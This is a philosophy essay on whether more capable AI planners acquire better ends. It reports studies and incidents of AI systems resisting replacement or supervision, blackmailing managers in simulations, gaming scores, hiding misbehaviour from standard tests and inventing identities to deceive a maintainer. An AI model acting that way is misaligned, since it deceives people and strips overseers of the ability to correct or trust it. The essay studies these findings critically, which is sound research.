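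If a future system really did step back from its goals and ask which of them give it reasons, Korsgaard's argument would apply to it, and if the argument is sound, the system would be under the moral law. It could still act badly, since Korsgaard allows for defective actions, and it could govern itself by a law that covered only its own interests, as the swindler does. Even a sound argument would therefore give engineers no assurance about how the system would behave.

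One of Korsgaard's arguments also fits machines badly. She says that everyone has to share at least some reasons, because everyone has to cooperate with their future self. A language agent that runs for four minutes and keeps no memory has hardly any future self to cooperate with. A system that runs as a thousand copies could share reasons among those copies and with no one else.

### Life forms, makers and the rational wolf

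Foot evaluates living things by their life form, but a program that buys towels has makers and a purpose instead of a life form. A purchasing program is good if it buys what its owners want. If the hotel chain does not care how the mill treats its workers, the program is not defective for buying there, just as a sharp knife is not defective because a murderer can use it. By the same standard, a program built to cheat pensioners is good if it cheats them efficiently.

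On Foot's view, the people who build and use the program are the ones reasoning badly. They are human, so the workers' captivity gives them a reason to choose the other mill or to write a rule that excludes the first. This seems right for tools, but it is less helpful with a system that pursues its goals in ways nobody chose. If the makers of Mythos 5 wanted it to be honest, its invented identities were a defect, but only because of what the makers wanted.

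Some artefacts might have a life form, such as robots that mine their own metal, repair themselves and build their successors. Observers could describe how such robots live, much as biologists describe ferns, and could call a robot defective if it failed to repair itself. The organisational account of function, which Moosavi uses to defend Foot, might even allow that the robots' parts have functions of their own. But the standards would be specific to that kind of robot, and robots that never needed one another's help might have no more use for promises than the solitary aliens.

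Learning from human writing would not obviously give a machine a human life form. A language model can explain very well why people need to trust one another, for example, without needing anyone's trust itself. Chai and Railton point out that humans are the product of long selection for sociable capacities and emotions, while AI agents start from scratch, even if they learn from what people have written.

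A thought experiment in John McDowell's *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), written for a collection in Foot's honour, makes the problem more general. McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It can now step back from its inclination to hunt with the pack and ask why it should, when it could lie about and still eat its share. Even if someone truthfully tells it that wolves need to hunt together, it can ask what this has to do with what *it* should do. McDowell concluded that once a creature has reason, facts about its nature no longer settle by themselves how it should live.

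A machine that could reason about its goals could ask the same question about its makers' purposes, and "We built you to be honest" would answer it no better than "Wolves hunt in packs." In the human case, Foot's defenders can reply that facts about human life explain why people who reason well respond to the pensioners' ruin. They have no similar explanation for a machine, so anyone who thinks the ruin gives the machine a reason too will have to base that claim on something other than natural normativity.

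McDowell's view extends to machines more easily. He thought upbringing gives people a second nature, through which they come to see certain facts as reasons. Chai and Railton likewise think the "upbringing" of AI agents needs as much attention as that of humans, because nobody can write down as rules everything a decent person notices. If training could give a machine a second nature, it might come to see a locked dormitory as a reason to buy elsewhere. But other training might produce a machine that saw only prices as reasons, and McDowell has no argument that would convince it otherwise, just as Sukaina has none that would convince Harry.

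### Whether a machine sees anything as good

The towel program ranks the mills and picks the top one, which could count as seeing the cheapest mill as best, as the aim claim requires. Tenenbaum allows that something can appear good to an animal that has no concept of goodness, so lacking the concept need not disqualify the program. But if a high score is enough for something to appear good, then every strong move appears good to a chess program, and the aim claim becomes nearly trivial.

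Butlin uses Quinn's man who turns on radios to argue that a goal is not yet a desire. He infers that a genuine desire has to do more than combine with beliefs to produce action, and suggests two conditions:

- The process that selects actions must answer to a standard of success, which is whether the actions serve the agent's objectives. A language model's training mainly rewards predicting the next word, so it is an open question whether it has learned to do this as well.
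- The agent must acquire and change its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People lose interest in what keeps disappointing them, for example, and suppress wishes they disapprove of.

The Smallville characters fail Butlin's second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that these goals do count as desires and differ from an addict's cravings, because the characters use them in reasoning about how to achieve larger objectives. This does not answer Quinn's example very well, since the man in it can also reason about how to reach the radio. Butlin's condition may be too strict, however. If a hypnotist gave someone a lasting love of opera, it would be strange to deny that she really wanted to go.

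If the towel program sees nothing as good, defenders of the aim claim must say either that it does not act intentionally or that their claim covers only agents with real desires. Raz restricts the doctrine to actions done for a purpose, but this does not obviously exclude the program, which can generate an explanation for the chain of why it booked the lorry. Whichever option the defenders choose, little follows for morality, because a machine that saw cheap towels as good would still have no reason, on that ground alone, to care about the people who made them.

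### Whether a machine could be a real shmagent

The towel program looks much like Enoch's shmagent. It forms plans and carries them out without aiming to unify itself or make sense of its own conduct. Unlike Enoch's character, it never asks why it should be an agent. A language agent could print that question, but Ferrero would say that printing it is no more a challenge than a parrot's reciting it. A system that really weighed reasons for and against being an agent would be using thin agency to do so.

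Machines strengthen the case against Korsgaard in one way. A Kantian can doubt that Leffler's Martians are possible, and can credit an actual swindler with an unnoticed commitment. But engineers can read every line of a program of the 1988 kind, follow it from its beliefs through the filter to the order for towels, and confirm that no step gives any force to the workers' reasons. A Kantian then has to say that the program only computes and doesn't deliberate. That may be true, but the Kantian still has to explain what deliberation involves beyond finding options, comparing them and settling on one, without assuming that it includes morality.

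Nobody can read a language model in this way, because what it has learned is stored in billions of numbers. People who care about others also wrote much of its training data, so if the model gave weight to the workers, that might reflect the data rather than a requirement of deliberation.

### Whether a system blind to good ends is really intelligent

An opponent can say that the towel program is a poor test because it isn't very intelligent. Chai and Railton think that general intelligence cannot be separated from social intelligence and the capacity to make ethical decisions. They describe moral capacities as part of people's general skill at solving problems. Children's moral development is closely tied to learning to see things from other people's point of view, to predict what their actions will do and to ask for justifications. From the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures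 resist adults' requests when they think the requests are harmful or unfair.

The case becomes stronger with a vaguer goal. Suppose the hotel chain tells a system to run its hotels well. The system has to work out what that involves, and it will run them badly unless it recognises that guests want to sleep, staff resent unfair treatment and nobody should block a fire exit to save space. A system that needed each of these spelled out would be less intelligent than one that did not.

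But this shows only that it needs to *know* what is good for people. The swindler has this knowledge too, and uses it against her victims. The findings about children show that moral and other abilities develop together in human beings, but not that one is a part of the other. Chai and Railton themselves warn that capable AI agents may lack whatever disposes people to be sociable and avoid doing harm.

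The opponent has a better argument from autonomy. Formosa and colleagues hold that a fully autonomous agent must be able to reflect on its values and revise them. A system that can find many ways to save money but can never assess whether saving money is worthwhile does seem to lack self-direction, however good it is at choosing means.

This view of autonomy is plausible, but it leaves open what the system would conclude on reflection. The system might test the goal of saving money against its other goals and keep it. That would be a mistake only if there were good reasons to give up the goal, such as the workers' captivity, that counted whatever the system's goals were. To say that such reasons exist is to repeat the reasons claim, and calling the system unintelligent is not an argument for that claim.

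### Persons with a sense of justice

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what a machine would need to be a full member of a political community. They take their answer from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought such members have two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires conscious experience, so a machine could in principle have both.

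Acting *from* principles of justice is harder than merely acting in accordance with them. The swindler acts in accordance with justice towards her partner, but she would cheat him if she no longer needed him. Rawls wanted citizens who would keep to fair terms even when the balance of power shifted in their favour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that this reliability is what matters, and that it does not require feelings. Researchers could test a machine by putting it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and checking whether it kept to the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might notice the test and behave differently outside it.

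Reliability does not seem to be enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a monitor that intercepts any rule-breaking action is one mechanism that could do the job. But if a guard followed the swindler everywhere and stopped her whenever she tried to cheat, she would keep to fair terms in every circumstance, and nobody would say that she had acquired a sense of justice. They could answer that the monitor is part of the machine, whereas the guard is not part of her. Even so, a part that only blocks actions the rest of the system keeps generating looks more like a guard than a conscience. Their other suggestion, altering a model's internal representations to see whether its behaviour changes, is more promising because it might show whether principles of justice actually lead the model to its decisions.

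Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, agrees that the capacities moral agency needs, such as acting and responding to moral reasons, do not require consciousness. In her thesis she also distinguishes moral agents that can act wrongly from those that can also be responsible for what they do. Formosa and colleagues likewise allow for a limited artificial moral agent without experiences. All of them think that present systems fall short, and Fourie considers it unlikely that any AI meets the standard for moral agency. He adds that the law need not wait until one does, because corporations can already own property and be held responsible for what they do, although no one has shown that they have moral motives.

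Rawls's distinction helps the swindler's defenders more than her critics. He contrasts full members of society with "merely rational" agents, who pursue their own good and do not recognise other people's claims as having any independent force. The swindler is such an agent, and Rawls does not suggest that she contradicts herself, but she lacks what would make her *reasonable*. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that the two powers will simply appear as AI systems improve, and expect that someone would have to design them in. If so, a machine could become a much better planner without acquiring a sense of justice.

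### Accounts based on ends and advantage

Views that base reasons on what an agent wants need the least adjustment to apply to machines. For Williams, the towel program would have a reason to avoid the first mill only if it could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from its existing motives, none of which concerns the workers. If Butlin is right that a goal like the program's is not a desire, Williams should probably say that the program has no reasons, not even to buy towels. The program would then show that planning does not need morality, but it would not be an example of an amoral being that responds well to reasons.

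Smith's argument runs into trouble at an earlier step for the towel program than for people. Lindeman defended the argument's first half by appealing to human aims that are never finished, but the program's job ends on 1 May. Like a missile, the program can be excellent of its kind without preserving its ability to know the world, so Smith can't argue from a concern for its own ability to a concern for anyone else's. A system with open-ended goals would have reason to protect its own abilities, but Smith would still have to show that it has reason to protect other people's. Kornai hoped that Gewirth's proof would bind any machine that acts for purposes, but the premise that critics dispute is no easier to defend for machines than for people.

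Gauthier's argument requires only that an agent have interests and that other parties can affect them. It doesn't require a human nature or a conscience, so it also applies to agreements among AI agents. The towel program has a reason to pay the mill on time if the chain wants to buy there again. But the workers can't benefit or harm the program, so this argument gives it no reason to choose the other mill.

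## Whether more capable artificial planners come to have better ends

The hotel chain's towel-buying program orders from a mill that locks up its workers. A much more capable program would notice more than prices, and one might hope it would also come to care about what it noticed. If the prediction claim held for machines, engineers could make AI systems more decent just by making them more capable.

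### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The best-known reason to doubt that more capable planners come to have better ends is the orthogonality thesis, from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, could have almost any degree of intelligence. On this view, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

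"Almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality", which many philosophers use for something richer. Parfit may be right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but someone with this indifference could still plan very well. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but an excellent planner could lack whatever it takes to understand them.

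The thesis therefore doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as similar to Hume's view but narrower, because it is about intelligence and final goals rather than reason and morality. Foot could accept the thesis and still hold that the swindler, who plans well, reasons badly.

Bostrom's thesis is also about which agents are possible, whereas the prediction claim is about what will actually happen. A brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips might be possible, yet the ways people actually build intelligent machines might nearly always produce machines with better goals. Bostrom thought that a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That looks less certain now that developers train their most general systems on human writing.

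### A morality explosion

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what would happen if machines designed more intelligent machines, which designed still more intelligent ones. He reasoned that if Hume was right, a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was, so the people who build the first machines would have to get the values right. If instead Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, then the explosion of intelligence should bring an explosion of morality.

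The Kantian answer is not entirely reassuring for the designers. A later machine might judge the values they gave it to be irrational and reject them, so the designers would have less control over what it did.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain. He pointed out that intelligence and rationality may not always occur together, and that Kant's conception of rationality may already include morality. An article on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that any Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine that was merely very efficient at achieving its ends might not be such an agent.

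Even Korsgaard's version of Kant does not directly imply that more capable artificial planners will come to have better ends, because a machine could be committed to the moral law without ever noticing that it is.

### Whether a clever machine would reconsider its goal

People sometimes give up goals because they come to think them worthless. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a superintelligent machine would not do the same. They challenge the argument that superintelligent AI might wipe us out. Its two premises are that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

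Müller and Cannon accept each premise on some reading of "intelligence", but think the two readings are incompatible. In the first premise, the word means general intelligence like that of humans, but greater, while in the second it means only skill at reaching a given goal. Someone brought up by her parents to count grains of sand could still ask whether this was worth doing. If a machine surpasses us at practically everything, it should surpass us at such reflection too. If it has only the narrower skill, Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be so dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, and it is unclear how it could start to acquire any.

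Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only skill at reaching goals. Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Because it still cares only about paperclips, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and so nearly always keeps the goal it has.

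There are exceptions. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence. Bostrom mentions a less exotic case. An agent makes keeping its word a final goal, and lets others check that it has this goal so that they will make deals with it. This agent is Gauthier's constrained maximiser again. In cases like this, better reasoning would make a machine more honest, though only towards those whose trust it needs.

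Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine that judges everything by a single fixed goal, but part of the dispute is whether capable machines will be like that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been just to make paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable goal with no such condition.

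Human beings usually judge their goals by several standards. The swindler wants comfort, takes pride in her work and has some regard for her partner, and she can use any of these to assess the others. A machine with a similar mix of goals might well revise them unpredictably. But this kind of reflection only makes an agent's goals more consistent with one another. The swindler's goals are already quite consistent, so she could reflect for years without changing them.

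### Whether knowing what is right would be enough

A sufficiently intelligent machine might discover through reflection that killing people is wrong. Häggström points out that greater intelligence helps an agent reach true beliefs and avoid false ones, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. So whether a very intelligent machine would come to believe that killing people is bad, whatever its own goals, depends on whether that is true.

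He concludes that three things would have to hold before we could count on intelligence to make a machine moral:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination a "tall order" and is sceptical, though he does not rule it out. He also notes that the combination might not save us. If the moral truth were that only pleasure has value, a machine that acted on it might turn everything it could reach, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

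The third condition resembles moral judgement internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. One might think that if both views are true, a superintelligent machine that knows the moral truths must be motivated to act on them.

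Dung argues that this misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of how anything will behave. Internalists can accept that a machine might write excellent papers on ethics, print the sentence "Killing is wrong", and then turn everyone into paperclips. They can say that such a machine, though no less dangerous, never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, just as they say that the swindler uses "wrong" only in an inverted-commas sense.

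The reply seems right, and it also answers the earlier suggestion about reflection. A machine might be better than any philosopher at working out what it ought to do and still not be motivated to do it. On Dung's view, the orthogonality thesis is only that final goals need not improve with intelligence, which is compatible with moral *reasoning* improving.

McDowell might object that nobody fully understands cruelty without being moved by it, so an unmoved machine would have a gap in its knowledge. But the gap would limit the machine only if it kept the machine from doing something. The swindler, who is supposed to have the same gap, predicts her victims' behaviour well enough to rob them. Dung says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis needs to show that having or learning some abilities depends on particular final goals.

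### Whether good ends come with learning

Peter Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) is the best attempt to show something like this. Railton suggests there may be a "root connection" between learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If there is, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would damage its general intelligence.

Railton uses infant learning to argue that simply trying to predict the world pushes a child away from a self-centred picture of it, and that ethical thinking needs a picture that isn't self-centred. An animal looking for food does better if it can represent where things are independently of where it is standing. Infants likewise get better at predicting people as they stop treating them as copies of themselves. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and later they understand that other people's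 desires and beliefs can differ from their own.

Railton also has an answer to the swindler. He accepts that manipulative people can do well for a long time by exploiting a community of honest ones, but he thinks that building and maintaining such a community is a different ability, closer to what AI researchers want. No known human community consists mainly of people who take whatever they can get in games of trust. A fleet of self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if the cars shared their data than if each withheld it to gain an advantage.

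This is a good argument that intelligent systems which learn together will have to cooperate with one another. It is less informative about how they will treat anyone else, since cars could share all their data and still give no weight to cyclists. Railton describes a system that models other people's goals and also gives those goals weight for their own sake. Modelling the goals is clearly useful for prediction, but giving them weight is a further step, which confidence tricksters don't take.

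Dung notes that Railton's suggestion is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Railton claims at most that machines will tend to acquire ethical abilities as they become intelligent, not that they must. His suggestion is a version of the prediction claim, so it needs evidence about how people actually train machines.

Dung draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The designers choose what earns points, and for nearly any choice they can train a system that is good at earning them. Some systems trained on video games learned to move in circles forever because this scored more than playing the game as its designers intended. Better training raised these systems' scores but did not lead them to play properly. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world problems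 from just any scoring rule, the case that matters most for Railton.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, which learn mostly from text, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks no intelligence could do without values, because any real decision has far too many possible consequences for a computer to work through, and an agent needs values to pick out the relevant ones.

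This may show that a capable agent needs a rich set of values, but not that those values must be good. The swindler is very good at telling what is relevant to her, such as which clerk checks signatures carefully. Heylighen himself thinks we still need to ensure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned, which would hardly be necessary if intelligence ensured that they did.

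### Bad lessons that spread

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test how closely a language model's values are connected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved model and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave bad answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. This effect, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly more generally, is called emergent misalignment.

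When the researchers trained a model on the same faulty code but presented it as material for a security course, the bad answers largely disappeared. So the earlier bad answers came from something the model had picked up about the kind of person who would hand over faulty code without a warning, not from the code itself.

The 2026 paper supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that existed before the extra training and seems to correspond to a type of character. When the researchers suppressed this pattern throughout training, the rate of bad answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been trained on the faulty code, the model gave bad answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

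Other researchers have found the same effect with different training material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks as training data that produce it, and mentions that even harmless data, such as outdated names for birds, can shift a model's apparent identity in unexpected ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of bad answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

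This offers only limited support for the prediction claim, or even for the old idea that the virtues come as a set, because the virtues are fairly loosely connected. If one vice brings others with it, perhaps one virtue does too, and a machine with any decency would tend to have a lot. But in the Llama experiment, a model still gave bad answers more than 20 per cent of the time after researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest, even though its honesty score rose well above its starting level, to over 74 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with the same overall rate of bad answers can misbehave in quite different ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was uneven across questions and partly predictable from the model's internal activity before the extra training.

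Good conduct can also be limited to certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on a mixture of faulty code and examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models looked well behaved in standard tests, but the bad answers came back when the instructions mentioned coding, and they were more frequent when the mixture had contained more faulty code. The swindler's honesty is limited in a similar way, since she would get full marks on a test that covered only how she treats her partner.

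Greater size does not seem to protect a model either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in 12 openly available models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Only two showed it consistently, and both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The models that had behaved best beforehand also tended to deteriorate most, though this may be partly because they had more room to get worse. Two models out of 12 are weak evidence, but if larger models are more prone to the effect, a likely explanation is that they are better at drawing general lessons from a few examples, including bad ones.

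### Constitutions drawn from moral philosophy

Good training also generalises. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, began with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They wrote four "constitutions", or lists of principles. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to human beings. Another model criticised and rewrote the first model's answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained copies of the first model on the results.

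Some copies were trained on ordinary helpful answers plus rewritten answers about only one topic, either harassment or illegal acts. They still became much safer across topics. Even the worst copy's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. The copies also picked up some of the philosophy. When asked whether they would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics, those trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with Kantian ones.

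So good values do tend to cluster together in language models, as do bad ones. But this counts against the hope that intelligence will supply good ends, because all the copies started from the same model with the same abilities, and training each on 1,000 examples gave them different moral outlooks. The clusters probably reflect the people who wrote the training text, since someone who recommends crimes in one paragraph is more likely to praise a dictator in the next. A model trained only on the writings of a clan that robbed outsiders might cluster honesty with robbery.

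Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, used the same method to ask what happens when a machine does acquire something like Aristotelian virtue. They compared three constitutions:

- The Virtuous one asked for honesty, temperance and justice, and also for autonomy, a sense of self-worth and the pursuit of excellence.
- The Subordinate one drew on Aristotle's notorious account of natural slaves, and asked for obedience and acceptance of an assigned role.
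- The Generic one asked the model to be helpful and harmless.

On ordinary harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or bullying, the Virtuous models did as well as the Generic ones and better than the Subordinate ones. But the Virtuous models were also the most likely to endorse statements about wanting more power, more abilities or less supervision, and the Subordinate models were the least likely. Larger models showed a similar pattern in 240 simulated office jobs, where they could read emails saying, for example, that the organisation planned to replace them or have a person approve their actions. The Virtuous models resisted such plans more often than the Subordinate ones.

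The title overstates this result. The researchers counted a model as acting against a plan whether it blackmailed a manager or merely argued or asked for the decision to be reconsidered, as a conscientious employee might. They acknowledge that they did not measure the models' ultimate aims. The Virtuous constitution also prescribes autonomy, so it is not very surprising that models trained on it showed a preference for less supervision.

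The experiment shows that a model's ends can be better in one respect and worse in another. A Virtuous model would be more likely than a Subordinate one to refuse to help the swindler if she were in charge of it, but it would also be harder to correct and more likely to resist an honest engineer who wanted to switch it off. Foot might add that courage and self-respect are virtues in humans because of how humans live. It does not follow that they are virtues in a machine whose judgement nobody can yet check.

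### Capable agents that misbehave

Most of these experiments test what models write in answer to questions, but the prediction is about how capable planners act. Mythos 5 invented identities to try to trick a software maintainer, which showed that a very capable model can still behave very badly.

Suppose hundreds of agents pooled what they had learned and broke into a company's systems together. They would need the abilities to share and cooperate that Railton considers central to general intelligence, but those abilities need not stop them from attacking outsiders.

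The Mythos 5 case doesn't show that more capable agents have worse ends, because a less capable model might have done the same if it had been able to. Capability increases the harm that an agent with the same ends can do, just as an angry adult can do more damage than an angry toddler. The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence about whether ends improve with capability.

### What would support the prediction claim

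Many people seem to assume that more capable machines will have better ends. In nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, Myers and Everett (2026, *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*) found that people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is better at telling right from wrong and more motivated to do right. These inferences affect how far people trust the machine and how dangerous they think it is.

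This evidence is about people rather than machines, but it gives us a reason to be careful with our intuitions. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into artificial minds, and borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. Many people find it obvious that a superintelligent machine would see how silly it is to fill the world with paperclips, and their confidence may have a similar source.

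To test the claim properly, researchers would have to vary how well machines plan while keeping the moral content of their training the same. Comparing a company's newest model with its older ones is not an adequate test, because developers usually change both at once.

Suppose the hotel chain commissions a series of purchasing systems, each a better planner than the last. They all have the goal of buying towels cheaply and have learned from the same material. They all have the information that the first mill locks up its workers and that no police raid will delay the order. If the better planners more often paid the extra 40p a towel to buy from the second mill, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would support the prediction claim. The support would be stronger if systems that engineers had trained to cheat pensioners stopped cheating as their planning improved.

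Researchers would then need to check whether the better planners were simply making better use of the moral ideas in human writing. They could repeat the test with systems that had learned to plan in simulated worlds, without any text. If those systems also began to spare the workers as their planning improved, the followers of Hume would find this hard to explain. If they instead kept buying from the first mill and only got better at hiding it from the inspectors, that would be strong evidence against the prediction claim, at least for machines of that kind.
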